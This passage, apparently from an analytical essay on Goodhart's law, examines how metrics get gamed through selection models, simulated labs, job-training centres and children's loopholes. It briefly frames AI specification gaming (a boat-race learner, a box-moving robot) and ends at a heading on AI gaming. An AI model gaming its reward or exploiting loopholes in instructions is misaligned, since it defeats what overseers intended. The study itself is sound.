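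Such huge errors almost never happen under a normal distribution (a bell curve). When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects a high value of the goal as well as a lucky error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that as selection gets stricter, the correlation between goal and measure among the top options fades, but extremely slowly, and the average value of the goal keeps rising.

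Large errors are much more common under a power law, a distribution often used for quantities such as the sizes of cities. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, stricter selection raises the average goal value at first, but even stricter selection brings it back to what it would have been without any selection. Along the way, goal and measure can become negatively correlated among the top options, because an option with a lower goal value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law the options that reach it tend to exceed it in proportion to the error they needed. In one such case with a threshold of 10, options with a goal value of 0 score 16.7 on average, while those with a goal value of 1 score 16.

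Strict selection on a measure can be counterproductive even when the measure correlates highly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly calculate that, when errors have thick tails and the correlation is 0.9, this can happen once selection is stricter than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. In another of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

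They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The measure underestimated this effect but had a 0.8 correlation with the goal. Of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scored highest on the measure achieved less than 2% of the best available value of the goal.

If the error is independent of the goal, strict selection can make a measure useless, but it does not push the result below the average of the whole pool. For that to happen, the error must depend on the goal. Suppose the ten extra scores come from cheating instead of clerical mistakes, and only bad teachers cheat. Then all of the top ten are bad, and the city would have done better to choose teachers at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with errors of this kind the result can be arbitrarily bad, even if the errors average zero at every value of the goal.

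Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study the dependence between goal and error in more detail. If the two are jointly normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the score rises, even when goal and error are related. They call this outcome benign. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of an unrelated error, each extra point on a very high score still adds about 0.8 of a point of real value.

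They also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a thinner tail, so thick tails are not always the greater danger. A principal needs to know both how large errors can get and how they relate to the goal, but usually observes neither.

Strategic behaviour is one way that errors in a metric can become related to the goal. In Chicago, the new penalties increased cheating mainly in weak classrooms, so false gains were more likely where pupils were doing badly. The same mathematics would apply if no one had cheated and a faulty scanner had happened to favour weak classes.

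### What the models leave out

These models support the conditions claim. An agent that responds to its score and has limited resources will tend to neglect whatever the score leaves out, and strict selection will favour errors if large errors are common enough. The mathematics is the same whether the agent is a person or a machine. The models also predict little damage when the score has little influence, when it covers most of what matters, or when selection is mild.

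They cannot support the process claim. Wang and Huang say that an agent need not literally maximize anything, as long as it behaves "as if" it did. They suggest testing this by checking whether an agent's choices under different budgets and prices are consistent with some fixed objective. A teacher who plans a timetable could pass that test, as could a learning algorithm that has learned a habit, or a group of schools in which those that kept their music lessons have closed. All three might divide their effort 8 to 2, so the split would not show which of them understood how the score worked.

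Selection models describe even less of the process than the other models do. The teachers who received 10 points by mistake did nothing to get them. In the other models, the agent arrives at the best division of effort, but the models don't describe how. Neither kind of model therefore provides a way to check for the signs of strategic understanding used in the earlier cases.

The two-task example also leaves out fabrication, since a higher score in it always reflects real work on task 1. A teacher who fills in pupils' answers, or a farm that sells the state potatoes that don't exist, raises the score without doing the work. The model can include faking as a third task that adds only to the score. Suppose faking adds the square root of the effort spent on it, and half the agent's motivation comes from the score. The agent then spends about 6.7 units of effort on task 1 and 1.7 each on task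 2 and faking. Adding faking raises the score from 2.83 to 3.87 and lowers the value of the real work from 4.24 to 3.87.

This extension leaves out the risk of punishment. More importantly, it takes the list of possible actions as given, so it predicts only how much an agent would fake if it already knew how. In Ovruch, somebody had to think of the potato scheme before anyone could decide how many nonexistent potatoes to report.

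## Can an institution game a metric without anyone intending it?

An organization may happen to work in a way that scores well. If a high score helps it survive, hire or attract imitators, its way of working can spread even if nobody designed it to raise the score or knows why it does. This kind of selection is the clearest support for John and colleagues' claim that proxy failure doesn't require intention.

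### Profit without calculation

Economists often assume that firms maximize their profits, although nobody knows enough about the future to do so. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a market can favour the most profitable ways of working even if no firm works out what they are. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. To survive, a firm only needs to be more profitable than its actual rivals, even if a higher profit was possible.

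In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they chose at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even though no traveller had changed route.

The same can happen to business methods. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they have not changed the size of their workforce. Firms that already used few workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm uses less labour. Alchian concluded that asking employers how they make decisions cannot show whether an industry will respond to wages. For the same reason, a city's head teachers could all honestly deny having changed their methods even though the average method in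 its schools had changed.

Long success does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and one player in each would have led for the whole decade by luck alone.

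Alchian accepted that people have purposes, but he thought foresight was sufficient but not necessary for success. In his account, firms copy successful rivals and sometimes innovate by accident when they copy badly. He also warned that a market can select only from what firms have tried, which may not include the best option. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary and mainstream economists admire his article, and the mainstream economists read it as a defence of profit maximization. His argument defends markets only to the extent that profit tracks what people value. Where profit doesn't track value, the same process still spreads whatever is profitable.

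### A hundred honest laboratories

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) applies this reasoning to research. The goal is true findings, the proxy is the number of publications, and the principals are the committees that award jobs and grants. The pressure to publish seems to have grown. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

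Their model simulates 100 laboratories, none of which cheats or changes its methods to get ahead. Each laboratory has three traits. Its power, $W$, is the chance that it gets a positive result when it tests a true hypothesis. Its effort, $e$, is the care it takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. Its replication rate is the share of its studies that repeat published work. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals publish new results only if they are positive.

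More effort makes a false positive less likely but slows the laboratory down. The chance $\alpha$ of a positive result for a false hypothesis, and the chance $h$ of starting a study in a given time step, are

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}, \qquad h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e.$$

All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. For laboratories with that power that do no replications, the formulas give the following results per 100 time steps:

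| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | Papers | True papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 8.0 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies with the same statistical power, but readers have to distinguish its 8 true findings from 60 false ones.

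At the end of each time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most from publishing. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, much as students learn methods from a supervisor. Each trait that can evolve has a 1% chance of changing by a small random amount, with increases and decreases equally likely. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million time steps each.

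A laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes only about 0.6% more than one with an effort of 75, but such small advantages accumulate over many generations. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort collapsed and most published findings became false. When they fixed effort and let power evolve instead, laboratories eventually got a positive result from every study, which Smaldino and McElreath considered unrealistic because no real laboratory could get away with it.

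In this model, hiring and copying do the optimizing, as a learning algorithm did in the boat race, and no laboratory is an optimizer. A scientist in the final generation could be sincere, hard-working and loyal to what their supervisor taught them, and still use methods that exist because they produce papers.

### Replication as a reward

Repeating published studies ought to expose careless laboratories, and Smaldino and McElreath tested this remedy in their model under favorable conditions. A new finding earned 1 point and a replication earned 0.5, whatever its result. A laboratory gained 0.1 points if someone confirmed its finding and lost 100 if someone failed to. Effort still fell. Forcing 25% or 50% of all studies to be replications slowed the decline, but effort eventually reached its minimum anyway.

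To find out why, they compared laboratories whose effort was fixed at either 75 (careful) or 15 (careless). With enough replication, careful laboratories could score higher on average. But some careless ones were lucky enough to avoid a failed replication, and these had the highest scores. Because the model copies the best of ten laboratories, the few at the top matter more than the average. The city that promoted only its ten highest-scoring teachers had the same problem, since it mostly rewarded errors.

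*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) checked Smaldino and McElreath's model against an independent version that Kohrt built from the published description. The new version confirmed most of the results but exposed a coding error. In the run where replication rates could evolve, the original program had ignored each laboratory's own rate. Smaldino and McElreath had reported that replication rose slowly to about 8%. In the corrected version, it rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps and then fell again.

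The point system explains most of this. At an effort of 75, a new study has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, so it earns 0.125 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. Careless replications earn as much as careful ones and take less time, so laboratories that did them became more common. Once effort had fallen so low that more than half of new studies came out positive, new studies again earned more on average than replications, leaving aside what a laboratory gains or loses when others repeat its work.

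Effort therefore fell at first because of the replications. An audit measure carries no reward, but these replications did, so they became a second proxy that laboratories could increase without working carefully.

### When careful work raises the score

The decline depends on an assumption that Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, dispute. In Smaldino and McElreath's model every laboratory draws hypotheses from the same bag, so careful thought cannot improve its chance of testing a true one. Stewart and Plotkin let effort improve the choice of hypothesis as well as the testing:

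$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{b_0 + b_1(e-1)}{e}.$$

A laboratory that makes the minimum effort ($e=1$) tests hypotheses that are true with probability $b_0$, and this probability approaches $b_1$ as effort increases. With $b_0$ at 1% and $b_1$ at 25%, effort rose over the generations, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate that the methods allowed, even without replication.

Effort collapsed as before when every laboratory was given the better hypotheses, 25% of them true, regardless of its effort. Good science was protected when the quality of a laboratory's hypotheses depended on its effort. In that case, a laboratory that cut its effort slightly chose worse hypotheses but still tested them quite strictly, so it got fewer positive results and published less.

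But the bad outcome was still possible. If laboratories already call almost everything true, better hypotheses hardly increase their output, and effort keeps falling. So where a field ends up depends partly on where it starts. It also depends on the field's methods. With these numbers and no replication, good science was stable only if the most careful laboratory could get its false-positive rate down to 8% or less.

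Both models contain an imperfect proxy and strong pressure to publish, yet they can lead to opposite results. As with the Texas high schools, it matters whether the easiest way to raise the score also serves the goal. Deciding between the models would require knowing how much careful theory improves hypotheses in a real field, which neither model shows.

### Agents who care about the goal

Smaldino and McElreath also left out any effect of scientists' desire to find the truth. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, added one. His model usually has 100 agents, each with an inherited way of working, which he calls a practice and describes by an angle $\theta$. A practice at 0° is aimed entirely at the proxy, and one at $\gamma$ is aimed entirely at the goal. The angle $\gamma$ therefore measures how far apart the proxy and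 the goal are. An agent who makes an effort $e$ produces

$$\text{proxy} = e\cos\theta, \qquad \text{goal} = e\cos(\gamma-\theta).$$

In the main version, $\gamma$ is 45°. With 10 units of effort, a practice aimed at the proxy produces 10 units of proxy value and 7.1 of goal value. One aimed at the goal produces 7.1 units of proxy value and 10 of goal value, and one aimed halfway between the two produces 9.2 of each.

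Agents choose how hard to work but not their practice. They weigh the effort against the satisfaction of serving the goal, weighted by $g$, and the prospect of beating competitors on the proxy. Losers sometimes drop out, and newcomers replace them, inheriting a winner's practice with small random changes.

Practices drifted towards the proxy when agents did not care about the goal ($g=0$), but stopped short of it when they did ($g=1$). An agent who cares about the goal but whose practice hardly serves it gets little satisfaction from working, so makes less effort and loses to an agent with a slightly better practice. The stopping point depended mainly on how well the proxy matched the goal and how much agents cared. Fiercer competition brought agents to that point sooner but hardly moved it.

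Braganza also tried letting agents choose their practices. The system then settled at roughly twice the angle, which means that it served the goal better. A simplified version of the model, worked out here, shows why. Suppose that each unit of proxy value is worth a fixed amount $w$ to the agent, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. The agent's effort is then proportional to $g\cos(\gamma-\theta) + w\cos\theta$. Selection favours the practice that gives the highest proxy score, while an agent who can choose picks the practice that is most satisfying overall. The two practices satisfy

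$$\tan 2\theta_{\text{selected}} = \tan\theta_{\text{chosen}} = \frac{g\sin\gamma}{g\cos\gamma + w},$$

so the chosen angle is exactly twice the selected one. With $\gamma=45°$ and $g=1$:

| Value of the proxy to the agent ($w$) | Practice that selection favours | Practice that agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5° | 45° |
| 1 | 11.3° | 22.5° |
| 3 | 5.4° | 10.8° |

The goal affects selection only where caring about it makes people work harder. People who choose their own methods can also accept a lower score to serve the goal. Gaming that nobody intends can therefore do more harm than a deliberate compromise by people who care about their work. If people care only about the score, selection and deliberate choice both lead to 0°.

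Braganza calls the resulting state "lock-in". Every agent values the goal and knows that the system serves it poorly, but those who move too far towards the goal fall behind. Like the other two models, this one shows what selection could do, but not that selection has done it anywhere.

### Evidence from real research

Smaldino and McElreath's main evidence concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. Small studies have low power, but they are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited warning about low power in 1962. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, with no upward trend over the period.

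This is good evidence that decades of advice failed, but it doesn't show that methods got worse, as they do in the model. Braganza argues that a drift that levels off fits the record better. The record could also reflect deliberate choice. *Reproducibility of science* (Eisner, 2018) quotes a model in which researchers should run small studies, with a power of 10 to 40%, to maximize their career success. The observed average falls within that range, so low power doesn't show whether scientists chose their methods by calculation or inherited them. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of the two and accept that the evidence is inconclusive.

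Surveys give indirect evidence about intent. In the Dutch survey *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (2022), half of researchers said they had frequently used at least one questionable practice in the previous three years, and one in twelve admitted to fabricating or falsifying research. Those who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to use questionable practices often, which could happen with or without intent to game the metric. Those who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices reported less fabrication and falsification. This suggests that some researchers weigh the risk of being caught before committing the most serious misconduct, although a correlation cannot establish this.

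Milder practices may be less calculated. *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (2026), a Portuguese survey of 1,573 researchers, found that about 91% admitted to at least one of twelve questionable practices but did not consider what they had done serious. People who had inherited a habit would probably talk about it this way, but so would people making excuses. One of the most common admissions was adding authors who had contributed too little, which can lengthen a publication list without making any finding false.

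A direct test would have to follow individual laboratories. Suppose that five of a field's ten laboratories have an effort of 80 and five have an effort of 20, for an average of 50. If two careful laboratories close and careless ones replace them, the average falls to 38. It also falls to 38 if all ten stay open and each cuts its effort by 12. Selection caused the first decline and changes within laboratories caused the second, but the yearly average is the same in both cases. The reviews of statistical power contain only such averages.

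Some of the cases in schools and workplaces are easier to classify. At the Chinese medical-device company, the same employees padded their queries less under the lower quota, so a change in who worked there cannot explain the fall in padding. Staff turnover also cannot explain the rise in cheating at Chicago's elementary schools, because the city had threatened to replace the staff of failing schools but had not yet done so.

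The speed of a change also helps show whether selection caused it. If 5% of organizations close each year, and all the newcomers use a certain trick, turnover can raise the share of users by at most five percentage points a year. A faster change means existing organizations have changed what they do. Selection is therefore a more plausible cause of slow changes, such as a shift over decades in the methods that a field's supervisors pass to their students, than of a jump in the month after a new target.

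Imitation falls between selection and strategy. Smaldino and McElreath note that a cheater may invent a trick that spreads because of its results. People who copy it, as Soviet managers may have copied one another's frauds, choose to do so without necessarily knowing why it works. Asking whether "the institution" understood its metric is too crude in such cases, because perhaps only one person among many did.

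Better training would help if scientists used poor methods only because they misunderstood statistics, but it might not help if selection favours those methods. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) that methods will worsen without any strategic behaviour if hiring and promotion are bottlenecks and exploitable metrics help people get through them. A well-trained scientist who works slowly may then never get a laboratory in which to train others.

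### Campbell on blind variation

Donald Campbell, who formulated the law about corrupted indicators, also had a theory that would blur the line between selection and strategy. Smaldino and McElreath cite him among the philosophers of science who held that scientific theories evolve through variation and selection. In a 1960 article on creative thought, he applied the idea to individual minds. He argued that a person solves a new problem by producing candidate ideas, testing them in imagination or in practice, and keeping the ones that pass, a process he called "blind variation and selective retention". Here "blind" means that the thinker can't tell in advance which idea will work (otherwise there would be nothing left to discover), not that the ideas are random.

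If Campbell was right, the officials who devised the potato scheme in Ovruch generated variations and kept one that worked, as the simulated laboratories did. But the officials could do much of this in their heads or in conversation.

The main objection, made by the psychologist Robert Sternberg among others, is that human guesses are not blind, because knowledge steers people towards promising ideas before they test any. Opening a lock by trying four-digit codes in random order takes about 5,000 attempts on average, but someone who correctly suspects that the owner used their year of birth needs fewer than 100. Similarly, a teacher who wants higher scores will probably look at last year's test before considering an unrelated change, such as repainting the classroom.

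Campbell's answer was that such knowledge came from earlier blind trials, and that people search blindly again once they go beyond it. He may be right about where knowledge ultimately comes from, but his answer makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always trace a good guess back to some earlier trial. People also differ from the laboratory model in an important way, because they can use what they learned from other locks on one they have never seen. A random change in the model is as likely to raise effort as to lower it, whatever happened to previous laboratories. And the officials in Ovruch could discard a bad version of their scheme before anyone had reported any potatoes, while a laboratory with unproductive methods has to use them and fall behind before those methods disappear.

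## What does strategic understanding add to human gaming?

Selection can spread only methods that somebody has already used, whereas people can read a new rule and devise a way around it the same day. They can also work out what the rule-makers wanted, hide what they are doing, recruit accomplices and lobby for a different rule. The simulated laboratories could do none of this, so these abilities are the best reason to think that human gaming differs from machine gaming.

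Strategic understanding can also be partial. An employee may know that the company wants 200 queries a month and have no idea why.

### Reacting to a policy before it takes effect

By the 1970s economists were using statistical models of past data to predict what new policies would do. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models were good at short-term forecasts but useless for this purpose. They had the form

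$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a set of fixed numbers describing how people and firms respond. But people's responses depend on what they expect the government to do. A government that changes its policy rule therefore changes $\theta$ as well, and the old estimates stop applying. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

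Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Owning the machine for a year costs the firm its price plus the cost of capital, minus what the machine is worth at the end. If firms can claim a 10% tax credit for buying machinery, the machine's value next year depends on whether buyers of new machines will still get the credit then.

| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Cost of owning the machine for a year |
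|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 26.1 |
| None | 10% | 37.5 |
| 10% | None | 17.6 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9. A credit available only every other year moves it by 19.9, because firms put off buying until the credit returns and then rush to use it. The second effect is about seven times the first, the same ratio that Lucas calculated. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. An economist who assumed that firms saw every credit as permanent would miss most of the effect of an intermittent one.

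Lucas made the same argument about inflation. A firm that can charge more for its product doesn't know at first whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. In past data, output therefore rises with inflation. If the government then keeps inflation at 5% and firms know it, they ignore the first 5% of any price rise, and the extra output disappears.

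None of these examples involves gaming, and firms that rush to use a temporary credit are doing what the government wanted. The examples matter here because the firms react to a rule they have not yet experienced. Lucas did not assume that people have "unnatural powers of instantly divining" a policy. If a government changes its policy without announcing it, people adjust gradually, and outsiders can't predict how. A blind learner would also adjust gradually and would eventually break the old correlation. To react immediately, a firm has to understand the announcement, but it only needs to know when the credit ends, not why the government introduced it.

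### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects, in which optimization breaks the relationship between a goal and its proxy, into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Institutional example | Does it need another agent with its own aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing good luck | A city promotes the teachers with the best results, some of whom had an easy class that year | No |
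| Extremal | The score leaves the range in which it tracked the goal | A hospital fills more and more beds to look efficient, until it has none free for emergencies | No |
| Causal | The principal's own action changes the link between proxy and goal | A teacher trains pupils in exam technique, so the teacher's tests reveal less about what they know | No |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure for its own ends | A power company plans its maintenance around a known pricing system | Yes |

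The regressional kind requires only noise in the score. If real ability and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, teachers who score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points better than the average teacher. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind to beat, because a principal who knows how noisy the score is can discount it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure may change sharply at levels not seen before. Neither kind requires anyone to respond to the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang even count overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the accidents of its data, as a case of Goodhart's law.

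The causal and adversarial kinds differ in who acts. A teacher who changes marks on a test that only the teacher uses has spoiled their own measure, which is the causal kind. The same act is adversarial if a school district uses the marks to judge the teacher.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes electricity markets that set prices by optimizing known criteria. The owner of a power line or plant can time maintenance to move those prices in their favour, as Enron, the power company in the table, did legally. To do this, the owner must predict how someone else's optimizer will react.

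Manheim and Garrabrant model such foresight with two equations, in which $P$ stands for the principal and $A$ for the agent:

$$M_P = G_P + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \times X.$$

Suppose a city gives each bid for building work a score $M_P$, which is the bid's quality $G_P$ plus an irrelevant factor $X$, such as how polished the presentation is compared with the average. A contractor who knows this submits bids for which $X$ times $G_A$ is high, where $G_A$ is how far the bid's profit is above or below average. Its profitable bids will then tend to be polished and its unprofitable ones plain. Average profit across all its bids can look ordinary, but because the city favours polish, it keeps choosing the profitable ones.

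However, an agent can have its own aims without understanding the principal's. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify as adversarial the "cobra effect", in which a principal creates an incentive and the agent responds in an unwanted way. A learning program that repeats whatever earns reward can fit that description without any information about who set the reward. The adversarial kind therefore needs strategic understanding only in some of its forms, and the other three kinds need no second agent.

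### Timing the end of job training

In 1982 the United States reorganized its job training for poor people around performance measures. More than 620 local centres ran the programme, and those that beat their targets received slightly larger budgets. The goal was a lasting rise in trainees' earnings, which is slow and expensive to measure. An experiment at 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. The main proxy was therefore the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres chose that day.

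Under an earlier programme, centres could leave cases open indefinitely, and some kept them open for two or three years after the last contact. The Department of Labor responded by requiring centres to close a case after 90 days without training. On average, centres closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise they waited until the trainee found one, and reported a failure only when the 90 days ran out. If they had closed every case on the last day of training, their reported employment rate would have been about 20% lower.

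A conscientious caseworker who kept helping people until they found work might produce the same pattern. That less easily explains what centres did at the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre with a 64% target has closed 100 cases and still has ten unemployed people whose training is over.

| Employed among the 100 closed cases | Rate if the ten stay open | Rate if the centre closes them now | Best choice |
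|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 45% | Close them, since this year's award is lost anyway |
| 66 | 66% | 60% | Hold them over to next year |
| 80 | 80% | 73% | Close them, since the award is safe |

Real centres behaved much like this. They closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner when the centres were far above or below the target than when they were close to it. Nothing obvious about the trainees' needs explains that pattern. Like the Soviet managers who held back output, the centres were protecting next year's result.

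Centres that timed their reporting the most also had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think that monitoring the caseload took staff away from training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) concludes that strategic reporting damaged the programme's real goal. Another possible explanation is that weak centres had more reason to manipulate their figures.

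The year-end pattern is good evidence that managers knew how the score worked, because a centre that learned only from its own awards would have had fewer than ten year-ends to practise on before the department replaced the measure in 1990. But managers may have copied one another. Courty and Marschke say that managers learned to game the measures through daily work, and their data do not show that gaming began on the first day.

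From 1990 the department measured employment over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke then asked managers at 13 centres what had changed. Nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said caseworkers now kept track of people until the follow-up period ended. One centre called its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or pressed employers to keep people on. All of them stopped offering placement help after the third month. These are recollections from a handful of managers, and some of the help was probably useful, but the measure determined when it ended.

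Courty and Marschke suggest checking employment on a random day within a long period. Managers could not prepare for an unknown date, so they would have to spread their efforts across the period. This could also work on a blind learner, because no particular day would earn more reward than another.

A measure can track its goal poorly even if no one games it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the programme's short-term measures had a weak and sometimes perverse relationship with its long-term effects, but those measures could have been poor from the start. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how well a measure tracks the goal before and after it is tied to incentives. If the correlation falls, agents have probably begun to raise the measure in ways that don't advance the goal. Data from a public organization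 were consistent with this. The test detects gaming whether agents plan it or learn it by trial and error without understanding why it works.

People can also try to change the measure. In 1990 the department dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in work, because officials believed it discouraged longer courses. Companies that sold relatively expensive classroom training to the programme had lobbied for the change. They stood to profit, but they may also have been right about the courses, so lobbying against a measure is not always a way of gaming it. Lobbying does require knowing who sets the measure and what might persuade them.

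### Loopholes in childhood

The training centres needed to know only the rule, but exploiting a loophole in a request also requires knowing what the other person wants. The psychologist Tomer Ullman once told a child to put down a tablet, and the child put it on the table and carried on watching. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, treat this as deliberately choosing a possible but unintended meaning. The child has to recognize what the adult meant, see that the words allow another meaning, and prefer that one because it suits the child better. A toddler who misunderstood the request might do the same thing, but would not be exploiting a loophole.

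Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. On average, the habit began between five and six. Among children who had given it up, it peaked at seven or eight and ended at nine or ten. A few parents reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think these were probably honest mistakes.

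They then turned real examples into nine short stories, each with three endings, in which the child obeys, disobeys or finds a loophole. They asked 55 adults how much trouble the child would be in, how upset the parent would be and how funny the parent would find it. On a four-point scale, the adults rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower for trouble than open disobedience, and rated them funnier. A pilot with 20 children aged four to ten gave similar results for trouble. The gap between loopholes and disobedience was 0.61 points for the younger half and 1.16 for the older half, though the sample was too small to be sure the gap grows with age.

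*Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, makes the age pattern clearer. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as disobedience, while children aged five to eight expected it to bring less. The child-development site BOLD describes another task, in which the researchers asked children aged five to nine to help a character be "a little tricky or sneaky" about a parent's request. Older children came up with more loopholes, and by age eight children could reliably think of them.

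Simple arithmetic shows when a loophole is worth using. Suppose that watching the tablet is worth 3 to a child, punishment for refusing takes away 4, and punishment for using a loophole takes away 1. Obeying is then worth 0, refusing is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the loophole is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the child does best to use the loophole. If punishment for refusing took away only 0.5, refusing would be worth 2.5 and the child would do better to refuse. A child who didn't want to watch would obey. Adults seem to reason in much the same way. In *Loopholes*, a related set of studies, people expected others to use loopholes most when their goals conflicted and refusing would have serious consequences. They also reported that people most often use loopholes with equals and superiors.

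During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block a crowd of marching workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as instructed, then sat still while the workers ducked underneath. They had obeyed the order, so it was hard to punish them. English hospitals used a similar loophole when they reclassified trolleys as beds.

The loophole studies cannot show that gaming in general needs understanding, because they define exploiting a loophole as intentional. For the same reason, *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children and Large Language Models* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues) treats talk of AI systems exploiting loopholes as anthropomorphic. But the studies do show that a person who understands what the principal meant can choose the kind of gaming that is easiest to excuse.

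### Why people decline to game

Someone who can see what another person wants can also provide it when the rule doesn't require it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) compares an imperfect reward to a contract that leaves things out. Suppose an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker will almost certainly walk around it. Social norms and the law supply unwritten terms, such as not breaking the employer's property. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The careful worker and the child with the tablet both infer an unstated wish but act on it differently.

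Norms also limit which loopholes are worth using. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, found that intentional misunderstandings are worse when they involve a moral violation. Bridgers and colleagues had suggested that a child who is told to stop hitting a sister and starts kicking her instead might get into more trouble than one who kept hitting her.

Bevan and Hood sorted people working under targets into four groups by motive. "Saints" voluntarily report their own failures. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures but do not falsify their figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the principal's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Reactive gamers show that caring about the goal does not always prevent gaming.

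RealKM's *The phantom breath tests* gives the British hospital trust St George's Healthcare as an example of a saint. The trust twice drew attention to failures in its heart and lung transplant programme and voluntarily stopped the operations. This is better evidence of restraint than honest reporting, because an organization may report honestly only because it is afraid or has found no way to cheat. The motive is still uncertain, since a hospital that expects others to discover its failures may disclose them first to protect its reputation.

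The decline in children's use of loopholes after age nine is ambiguous in the same way. Older children may have come to respect what their parents want. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that pleading misunderstanding stops working because parents no longer believe it from an older child.

### What needs understanding, and what it only speeds up

Gaming needs strategic understanding when it depends on something that hasn't happened yet or on what somebody else thinks. A firm that reacts to an announcement has had no feedback to learn from. The officials in Ovruch had to explain an untried potato scheme to the people whose help they needed, and a lobbyist has to know what the principal cares about. People who refuse to game a metric because they respect its goal must also know what that goal is, whereas a learner without strategic understanding refrains only if gaming doesn't benefit it or it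 hasn't yet found out how.

When the same situation recurs and the same response is rewarded each time, understanding adds only speed to gaming. Caseworkers closed large numbers of cases, so they could have learned to wait for a job offer by repeating what had worked. Teaching can drift towards tested content in the same way. The difference in speed still matters to a principal, because an annual review may catch a slow drift early but will come too late for gaming that starts on the first day.

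Concealment can arise with or without strategic understanding. If inspectors stop every scheme they notice, the ones that remain will be hard to see, even if nobody designed them to be. Hidden gaming is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when it appears before inspectors have caught anyone.

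## Do AI systems game blindly or with understanding?

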